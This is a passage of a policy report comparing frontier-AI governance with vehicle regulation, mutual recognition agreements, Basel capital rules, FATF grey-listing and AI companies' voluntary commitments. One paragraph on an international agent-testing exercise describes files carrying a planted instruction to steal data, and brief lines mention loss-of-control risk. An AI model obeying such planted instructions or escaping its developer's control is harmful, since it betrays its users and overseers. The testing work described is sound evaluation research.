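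The GTR had no such waiting period, because the parties to the 1998 Agreement established it at the June session. But like any GTR, it has no effect until a government writes it into national law. The one-month estimate is therefore wrong for both texts.

### What governments have done since

#### The United States

In January 2026 the US delegate told GRVA that the United States was proud of the work and would publish the draft GTR for comment. NHTSA published it that week and asked whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. It allowed 30 days for comments and later added 15 more.

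The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption but objected to much of the draft. US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether it complies. The Alliance argued that neither a comparison with a careful human driver nor a flat rule that the system must not cause collisions meets that test. It suggested putting the safety case in a separate documentation rule. It also worried that lawyers could obtain safety cases in lawsuits and that reviewers could reveal one company's designs to another.

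Before the vote, the law firm Sidley Austin wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the GTR into its own regulations. The United States voted yes, so it must report on its progress if it has not made a decision on it by late June 2027.

NHTSA has meanwhile concentrated on its own rules. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October the agency proposed further equipment rules for such vehicles, including cyan lights. Neither proposal would put the GTR into US law.

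NHTSA's work on driving behaviour is closer to the GTR. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify the skills a driverless vehicle needs and set objective tests for them before Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The effort followed repeated failures by driverless vehicles to stop for school buses, and Waymo's recall of thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA calls the skills "behavioral competencies", a term also used in the draft GTR. The Alliance had complained that the GTR gave no method for measuring them, a gap that US tests could eventually fill.

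#### China

China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving on 4 August, less than six weeks after the GTR vote. China took more than 16 years to turn the GTR on pedestrian protection into a mandatory rule, but this time its regulators had been drafting the national standard alongside the international one.

China's standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their intended conditions. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, track and road tests, and a Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether its driver is ready, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard also covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024,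 according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

China's delegate told GRVA in January that the national rule was based on the draft GTR but contained additional and more detailed provisions. How much a foreign carmaker benefits from the common text therefore depends on how much it would have to change or retest its vehicles to meet the Chinese provisions.

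#### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU already had its own type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, published in its legal database, EUR-Lex, in 2022. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) recommended that EU governments support both new texts, to help trade and avoid different rules within the single market. Regulation 185 will become part of EU law once it has entered into force and been published in the EU's Official Journal. EU legislation can make a UN Regulation compulsory or accept it as an alternative to the EU's own requirements.

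In June the UK government proposed using the competent and careful driver as its own standard for authorising vehicles. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported this and 39% had opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard. The Department for Transport argued that a higher standard would add to the international requirements and delay deployment. Governments can still exceed the common standard, but the UK case shows how it can discourage them from doing so.

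### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Rivalry between the United States and China did not prevent an agreement on driverless vehicles. The US Department of Transportation describes its policy in this field as part of a race with China to innovate, and the two countries' private robotaxi fleets together more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. But the GTR only solves a coordination problem. It does not require either country to slow down, share its technology or let in the other's cars. It is therefore good evidence that the two countries could agree on how to test a frontier model, but not that they would agree to stop training one.

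Industry support also made the agreement easier to reach. Carmakers lose money when they have to redesign and retest a vehicle for each market, and the Alliance hoped that the common text might one day lead to some reciprocity between the two groups of countries. Frontier AI developers can offer much the same model online in many countries, so they probably have less to gain from a common rule now. That could change if more governments adopted conflicting detailed requirements.

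The experts also had time to start with automatic steering and other limited functions and work up to driverless vehicles, in a forum that governments already trusted. Frontier AI has scientific panels and national testing bodies, but no forum where American and Chinese regulators have spent years drafting technical rules together. It may also have less time. If the performance of leading AI supercomputers keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about a hundredfold in five years, which is how long NHTSA says the vehicle rules took to draft.

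A driving system also has a limited task, which is to move a vehicle safely from one place to another, and its maker can restrict it to certain roads or weather. People can use a frontier model for programming, medical questions, fraud or research on dangerous viruses, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. Regulators could require a safety case on a narrower question, such as whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such a case would be much easier to assess, but it would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to include.

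The human benchmark transfers even less well. It works for vehicles because human drivers do the same job on the same roads, and governments have decades of crash statistics for them. A careful doctor might serve as a benchmark for a model that gives medical advice. But when the danger is misuse, the relevant comparison is between what a criminal can do with the model and without it. A developer losing control of a system that can run as thousands of copies has no human equivalent. Regulators also could not wait for accident statistics, because a single accident might be catastrophic.

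The safety case is probably the most useful part of the vehicle rules for frontier AI, because governments can require one before they agree on a numerical limit. But someone has to be able to judge it, and the Alliance claimed that no government yet had the technical capacity to assess driverless vehicles in the depth the draft called for. The Alliance had an interest in avoiding such reviews, so it may have exaggerated. The shortage of expertise is likely to be worse for frontier AI, where developers largely design their own evaluations and choose which results to share.

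## Mutual recognition: accepting another state's safety checks

Governments that lack the experts to judge a safety case could share the work by relying on each other's checks. Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's approvals or test results as if they were its own. The United States and China have stayed out of the 1958 Agreement, which applies this to vehicle approvals. But in 1998 the United States agreed to accept European checks on several other kinds of product. Some of those arrangements worked and others never really started, and comparing them helps show what mutual recognition would need to work for frontier AI.

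Mutual recognition has five requirements:

1. Both sides use the same requirement, or at least the same test, so that each knows what a pass means.
2. Each side has a competent authority that can do the checks or supervise the laboratories that do them.
3. Inspectors from the two sides have worked together long enough to trust each other's results.
4. Each side tells the other promptly when something goes wrong.
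5. Either side can stop accepting the other's results if it loses confidence in them.

### Recognising a test or recognising an approval

A laboratory measures how much radio noise a router gives off, and a regulator decides whether that is too much. A state can recognise foreign test results, which spares the company a second round of testing, and still apply its own rule. If it also recognises foreign approvals, it gives up much more control, because the foreign regulator decides whether the router is acceptable.

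Two states can recognise each other's test results without having the same rules. A French laboratory can test a router against American limits for a company that wants to sell it in the United States. Two governments could likewise accept each other's measurements of what a frontier AI model can do while disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release.

### What the EU and the United States agreed in 1998

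The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covers six sectors, each with its own annex. Under Article 3, each side accepts checks by the other's laboratories and authorities as evidence that a product meets the importing side's rules. Under Article 4, accepting these checks does not mean accepting the other side's standards.

Each annex began with a transition period in which regulators could build confidence in each other. The two sides could audit laboratories together if both agreed. When one side proposed a new laboratory, the other had 60 days to confirm or oppose it. Each side also had to give 60 days' notice of changes to its rules.

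A side that lost confidence in a laboratory had to explain why in writing and let the laboratory respond. Two committees then had ten days each to settle the matter. If they failed, the laboratory came off the list at the complaining side's request, so one side could remove a laboratory in about three weeks without the other's agreement. A regulator that found a dangerous product could ban or recall it immediately, as long as it explained the decision within 15 days.

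| Sector | What each side was to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Tests and certificates | In use since the early 2000s |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Tests and certificates | In use since the early 2000s |
| Recreational craft | Checks on boats and their equipment | Came into use, for a small trade |
| Electrical safety | Tests and certificates | The EU suspended it in the early 2000s |
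| Medical devices | Factory inspections and some product reviews | Never got past the transition |
| Medicines | Factory inspections | Stalled in 2001, restarted in 2017 |

#### Why some sectors worked

Telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility had clear numerical limits, and two competent laboratories with similar equipment should get similar readings. The US telecoms regulator was also starting to let private bodies certify equipment at home, so accepting European bodies was a fairly small step. Mistakes usually did little harm, since a faulty router is more likely to cause radio interference than a death. Even so, the two sides needed extra time. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, a list kept by the US trade office, shows that they had to amend the transition arrangements for both sectors before listing the laboratories.

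The electrical safety annex failed because the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, which required independent testing of many electrical products used at work, insisted on vetting European laboratories through its own programme. The United States also had little to gain from the annex, because most American manufacturers could already sell electrical goods in Europe by declaring for themselves that the goods met European rules.

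Mutual recognition was harder still for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether private European firms, paid by manufacturers to review their devices, could work to its standards. The regulators never completed enough joint work to find out, and a wrong decision could have injured patients.

The United States later signed an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with the EEA EFTA states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These countries follow most of the EU's product rules, so the negotiators could have copied all six annexes of the earlier US-EU agreement. They kept only the three that had worked, which cover telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft, and left out electrical safety, medical devices and medicines.

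States can recognise each other's approvals when the underlying requirements are the same. In 2004, the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's approvals of certain safety equipment for ships, because both already applied the same international maritime conventions. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those conventions.

### How drug-factory inspections got a second start

Under the original medicines annex, the FDA had three years to decide whether each EU country's inspectors were equivalent to its own. The period ended in 2001 without a working arrangement. For more than a decade after that, American and European inspectors kept inspecting many of the same factories.

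In 2012, Congress gave the FDA clearer power to rely on foreign inspections, provided the foreign authority was capable of meeting US requirements. Capability was easier to establish than full equivalence. From 2014, FDA staff observed audits in which European inspectors examined another member state's inspectorate, so they could see what happened when the auditors found a weakness.

The two sides revised the annex in 2017. The FDA began recognising inspections by eight countries that November and added others as it finished assessing them, reaching all 28 EU members in July 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself if it has a reason to, and the FDA and its European counterparts still decide separately which medicines to allow. They recognise each other's evidence about how a factory is run, which frees inspectors to visit riskier factories elsewhere.

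The restart took about five years, from the first observed audits to the approval of the last country. It would have taken longer, and might have failed again, if the FDA had needed to approve all 28 inspectorates at once. An AI arrangement could likewise begin with two or three testing institutes and add the others as they become ready.

### When the trusted check was weak: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators rely on each other more heavily. Under an EU-US aviation agreement in force since 2011, the importing side's regulator validates the other side's certificate for a new aircraft by concentrating on new or unusual features and accepting most of the other regulator's work on the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it soon afterwards.

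The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS would move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the assessment did not know. MCAS also acted on the reading of a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so EASA, by relying on the FAA, was partly relying on Boeing.

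False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In December 2018, between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. That estimate became public only a year later.

The power to suspend did work, but regulators used it only after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, EASA followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that.

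EASA then reviewed the flight controls itself, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft. It cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The agreement survived, but EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would examine safety-critical systems on American aircraft more closely, and it did so with Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X.

EASA had both the authority and the engineers to examine MCAS more closely before 2019. A small AI institute that accepted another country's report might have neither. Late changes are also more common in AI, where a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools shortly before release, so a report has to identify exactly which version the evaluators tested.

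### What there is to recognise in frontier AI

No government approves frontier models in the way that the Netherlands approves a headlamp. China comes closest, but mostly tests for different things.

| Authority | Must developers take part? | Main subject of the checks | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | No | National security risks | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | None |
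| EU AI Office | Yes, for the most capable models sold in the EU | Developers' own evaluations and risk controls | No prior approval, but the Commission can order a model off the market |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for many services open to the public | Mainly the content of answers | A covered service must file before launch |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that its staff can measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. Another government might well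 want the results of tests done with this much access.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, called for a separate voluntary framework for early government access to models. It states that it creates no licensing requirement. The order bases the choice of models on a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold.

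The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consultative role, and that its link to CAISI's testing is unclear. The government did delay the release of Fable 5, but occasional delays give other states no standard to recognise.

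Since 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A Chinese technical standard sets pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Most of the risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights, so a British regulator could learn little from a high score about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The filing duty also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

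#### What the institutes have tested together

Governments founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has run three joint tests.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. A summary by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, reports that multilingual testing was feasible but that members needed to align their methods. The second tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The testers also found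 that grading involved subjective judgement, translations were imperfect and automatic grading had limits.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. The datasets for Singapore's part contained 158 tasks, split evenly between fraud and leaks, and two agents attempted tasks in nine languages. Two other models judged the results, people checked them, and the testers measured how often the human and automatic verdicts disagreed.

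What counted as a pass depended on the kind of task. If a user asked for something malicious, such as a fake passport, the agent passed only by refusing outright. If the request was harmless but a file contained a planted instruction to steal data, the agent failed if it refused the whole task. A laboratory that counted every refusal as safe would have passed that second refusal. Seah and colleagues stress that the exercise was mainly about methods, not model performance, so its scores are not safety findings for another state to adopt.

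According to the Korean summary, the United States was one of four countries that led the joint testing in November 2024. It does not appear among the participants in the third exercise, or in the report on the multilingual test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). But it is still active in the network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said that CAISI would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" there.

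### How frontier AI measures up

#### A shared requirement or test

The network agreed on its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do a task, and the interpretation of results. A safety regulator probably cares most about those subjects. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

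AI testing won't be as repeatable as measuring radio noise, even with a common method. The guidance recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but acknowledges that evaluators may need different prompts to get the best performance from different models. A skilled team may therefore find a dangerous capability that another team misses. A useful test report has to record what the evaluators tried as well as the score.

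A shared legal requirement is further away. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but current US policy leans against it.

#### A competent authority

The US centre has weakened since May. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Closer ties might bring the centre more money, but they give other governments reason to wonder who approved its findings.

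Private auditors could do some of the safety checks. In September, six US companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under the 1998 agreement, a government authority had to designate and monitor each laboratory. AI auditors have no such supervision, and the companies they audit often choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an accreditation body for auditors.

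#### Joint inspection

The closest thing to a joint inspection came in late 2024, when the US and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. China has not taken part in anything comparable with either institute. But in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. Pooling benchmarks would be a start, but it wouldn't let foreign inspectors see how a Chinese authority handles a model that fails.

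#### Information when something goes wrong

An authority cannot easily recognise another state's test without being allowed to see it. The benchmark under the US order is classified, and the order's nondisclosure rules protect developers' models. The Associated Press reports that the US centre has stopped publishing its assessments, although it still asks for comments on methods, most recently in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

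Some secrecy is reasonable. A published test on biological weapons could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model on the questions. Canada's institute recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details. Governments could share those details confidentially, the way the 1998 agreement allowed for trade secrets.

#### A way to suspend

Suspension is the easiest requirement to write into an agreement, but it may achieve less for AI than it did for aircraft. Although a state can stop accepting a foreign institute's reports overnight, it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to do more of its checking before release.

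### What is missing, and what could start now

The United States mainly lacks an authority that can vouch for test results. Its testers have had better access to frontier models than most governments could expect, but they have no binding standard to test against, little visible independence and no established way to share findings with other countries. Congress could fix this without creating a licensing system by giving the US testing centre a stable budget, requiring it to report its methods and allowing it to share results with foreign partners.

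China has an authority with legal power over public services, so the first thing it lacks is a shared test. Its regulators would have to measure cyberattack, weapons and loss-of-control risks in a way that others could reproduce. Joint inspection would come next and would be difficult for both sides because of the secrets involved.

Recognition of approvals is therefore not feasible, but at least some members of the network could accept each other's test reports on one narrow subject. Suppose the British institute tests a new American model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. With the developer's consent, it sends the report to Japan's institute, which accepts the measurements, repeats a small sample of the tests and decides for itself which safeguards to recommend. The report would include the exact model version, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and whether the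 model's safeguards were on. It would lapse after any major change to the model.

Developers would face fewer requests to run similar tests, and smaller institutes would get results they could not produce alone. The US centre could take part under its existing voluntary approach if developers agreed and the White House allowed it to share. The arrangement would not cover a developer that refused testing, and each state would need its own agreement with the others. Under Article 19 of the 1998 agreement, one side's recognition of a third country's laboratories did not bind the other, and an AI version should probably keep that rule until institutes know each other's work better.

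China and the United States could begin with open-weight models, which both can download without asking for access. All three models that Korea AISI lists for the network's first two exercises had open weights. American and Chinese evaluators could agree on a test, run it separately on the same model and compare the scores. They would learn whether their methods agree, and neither side would have to show the other an unreleased system. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began a dialogue on AI in September, which would be an obvious place to propose the exercise.

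## Soft standards: common rules without legal force

American and Chinese evaluators could agree on a common test without either government signing a treaty. Such a test would be a soft standard, a common rule with no binding force in international law. Bank supervisors have set the world's capital rules this way for decades, and both the United States and China take part. AI companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, with weaker results so far.

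### Why anyone follows a voluntary rule

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes a standard for installing fire sprinklers. The association cannot make anyone comply, but many local governments copy the standard into their building codes, and an insurer may charge more for a building that does not meet it. Buyers can also put pressure on companies to meet a standard. Carmakers, for example, commonly refuse to buy from parts suppliers without a certified quality system.

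Governments have two other ways to encourage compliance with a voluntary rule. One is to review each other's laws and publish the results. The Basel Committee relies on this kind of peer review and on national law. The other is to name the states that fall short so that banks and investors avoid them, which the Financial Action Task Force does in addition to peer review.

### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

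The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. Its decisions "have no legal force", according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). But in the Committee's *BCBS Charter*, members promise to apply its standards at home by an agreed date and to let other members review the result. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that many countries outside the Committee also copy the standards.

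The best-known standards set how much capital a bank must have. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to small companies. In a simplified version of the rules, the loans count in full and the bank needs capital worth 8% of them, or €80 million. If its government lets banks count such loans at 75% of their value, the total falls to €750 million and the bank needs €60 million. It can still report a capital ratio of 8%, but it has €20 million less to absorb losses.

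#### From Basel into national law

Once the Committee agrees a standard, each member writes it into domestic rules. In the EU, the Parliament and the member governments pass legislation. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issue regulations. The standard does not legally bind states, but banks comply with the domestic rules because their own supervisor can punish them.

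Countries can take years to adopt soft standards. The last parts of Basel III, the package of banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, were due on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee, the revised credit risk rules were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the market risk rules in only about 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that only about a third had fully implemented every revised standard.

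#### How other members grade the gaps

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a review that takes about a year. The government under review first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text line by line and estimate how much each gap changes the ratios that a sample of banks report. The sample normally covers at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. Guidance that banks are free to ignore does not count as implementation. A rule stricter than Basel's counts as compliant, but it cannot make up for a weak rule elsewhere. A second team checks the draft report, and the full Committee approves it for publication.

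Each component of the rules gets one of four grades, depending on whether the gaps have no, limited, significant or severe impact on financial stability or fair competition. As a rule of thumb, the overall grade can be at most one step above the lowest component grade. The EU and the United States received their grades in December 2014.

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
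| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant (since 2025, "partially non-compliant") | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall grade** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) attributes the EU's lowest grade to an exemption for certain derivatives, which meant banks did not need capital against the risk that the other party to the trade would become less creditworthy. The two low US grades in the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* concerned securitisation and market risk.

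A bad grade brings no fine, but governments often respond to one. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reported that reviewers had found 98 flaws in national rules and that authorities had dealt with most of them. Governments can also correct their rules during a review to get a better grade. But the EU has kept its derivatives exemption through later rewrites of its banking law. Peer pressure seems to work better on oversights and small gaps than on gaps a government has chosen deliberately.

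The handbook also addresses delay by giving the lowest grade to any member that has not published all its final rules by a set date. The grade stands until the member publishes them. The 1998 vehicle agreement has no such rule.

#### The United States writes its own version

US regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules in 2023, and banks fought it. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew that proposal and issued a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new plan would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20% (Chinese financial site 中财网, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), almost four years after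 the deadline.

The United States may still meet the standard after the cut, because Basel sets only a minimum and some American rules were above it. Other members will assess the rules when the Committee reviews them. The Committee expects to publish its findings on the United States and the EU in the second quarter of 2029, and on China in the fourth. But the episode shows how much a powerful member can change the common text when writing it into its own law. The common text has nonetheless survived a change of government, since an administration hostile to regulation is still finishing the American version.

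### Money laundering and the grey list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later added standards against the financing of terrorism. Its 40 Recommendations include checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments. The United States and China are both members, and most other countries have accepted the standards through regional bodies.

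Countries check each other through mutual evaluation. A team of experts from other countries reads the country's laws, visits it, and interviews officials and private firms. The team grades compliance with each Recommendation on a four-step scale much like Basel's. It also judges whether the system works in practice, for example whether the country convicts launderers and recovers the money. A new round, which began in late 2025 and will last almost six years, puts more weight on how well the system works in practice.

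The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", if the country agrees to fix them. It puts countries that do not cooperate on a blacklist and asks other states to take measures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction, but a foreign bank may decide that extra checks on customers in a listed country cost more than the business is worth, and investors may treat the list as a quick measure of risk. The FATF therefore gets much of its force from private firms protecting themselves.

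#### How much a listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country is grey-listed. Their main estimates used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

The difficulty is that a country may lose investment for other reasons at about the same time, such as a rise in US interest rates or a fall in its credit rating. Counting variations and combinations, the economists had 2,842 possible variables to control for, too many for an ordinary regression. They used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso, which discards variables that add little to a prediction:

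1. The method picks the variables that best predict capital inflows, leaving out grey-listing.
2. It then picks the variables that best predict whether a country is on the grey list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of grey-listing on inflows, controlling for every variable picked in either step.

The second step matters because a variable that only weakly predicts inflows can still distort the result if it is closely tied to listing. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in inflows was 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6%.

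The size of the estimated fall depends on which quarters count as the time of listing. It was 4.8% when the economists counted one quarter on each side of the announcement and 8.2% when they counted four. Their main estimate used three. All these periods include time before the announcement, when investors may have been reacting to the same problems that led to the listing. Grey-listed quarters also made up only about 0.7% of the data, although the estimates stayed between 6.3% and 7.5% when the economists rebalanced the sample.

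A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared flows just before and after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the older estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter and the newer one $325 million to $650 million. The newer figures are probably a better guide to the effect of the listing itself, because the study tried to separate that effect from what investors had already expected. Only 40 to 70% of the loss reversed after a country left the list.

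Even the smaller loss gives a finance minister a strong reason to change the law. But Lagarda and Verastegui point out that the loss is not evidence that less money gets laundered, and they cite research arguing that listing can push poor countries into superficial compliance.

The evidence also has little bearing on the two leading developer states. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and Kida and Paetzold left China out because of its size and other unusual features. The FATF has never grey-listed China or the United States. Few banks could stop doing business with either, whereas they can drop a small country at little cost.

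### What AI companies have promised

Most soft standards for frontier AI are addressed to companies, so a developer can adopt them even if its home state would never sign a treaty.

| Instrument | Who has joined | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | No official body |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | About 20 organisations in the first round, none of them Chinese | No one; the OECD publishes the answers |
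| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Most large US developers, but not Meta | The EU's AI Office |
| China's AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 17 Chinese companies at the launch | No independent body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any organisation that pays for an audit | Private certifiers |

#### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By the next summit, in February 2025, they promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

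By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Not all of the 12 published frameworks can be credited to the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have fixed much of the shortfall without new science. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important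 as pausing development, and some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, helped design it. Still, if a company says only that it "may consider" a step, an outsider cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

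An earlier set of promises had the same weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it, and nobody had set up a way to check.

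#### The Hiroshima framework and the EU Code

The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code, covering subjects such as risk assessment, security and transparency. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, as did many organisations that do not build frontier models. Readers can compare the answers, but the OECD does not audit them or grade them as the Basel Committee would.

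An update to the reporting framework came out alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process. This is a bad sign, because a voluntary questionnaire depends on companies believing that governments care about the answers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a law, the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code to spell out duties in the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for developers of the most capable models, who must send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents by set deadlines.

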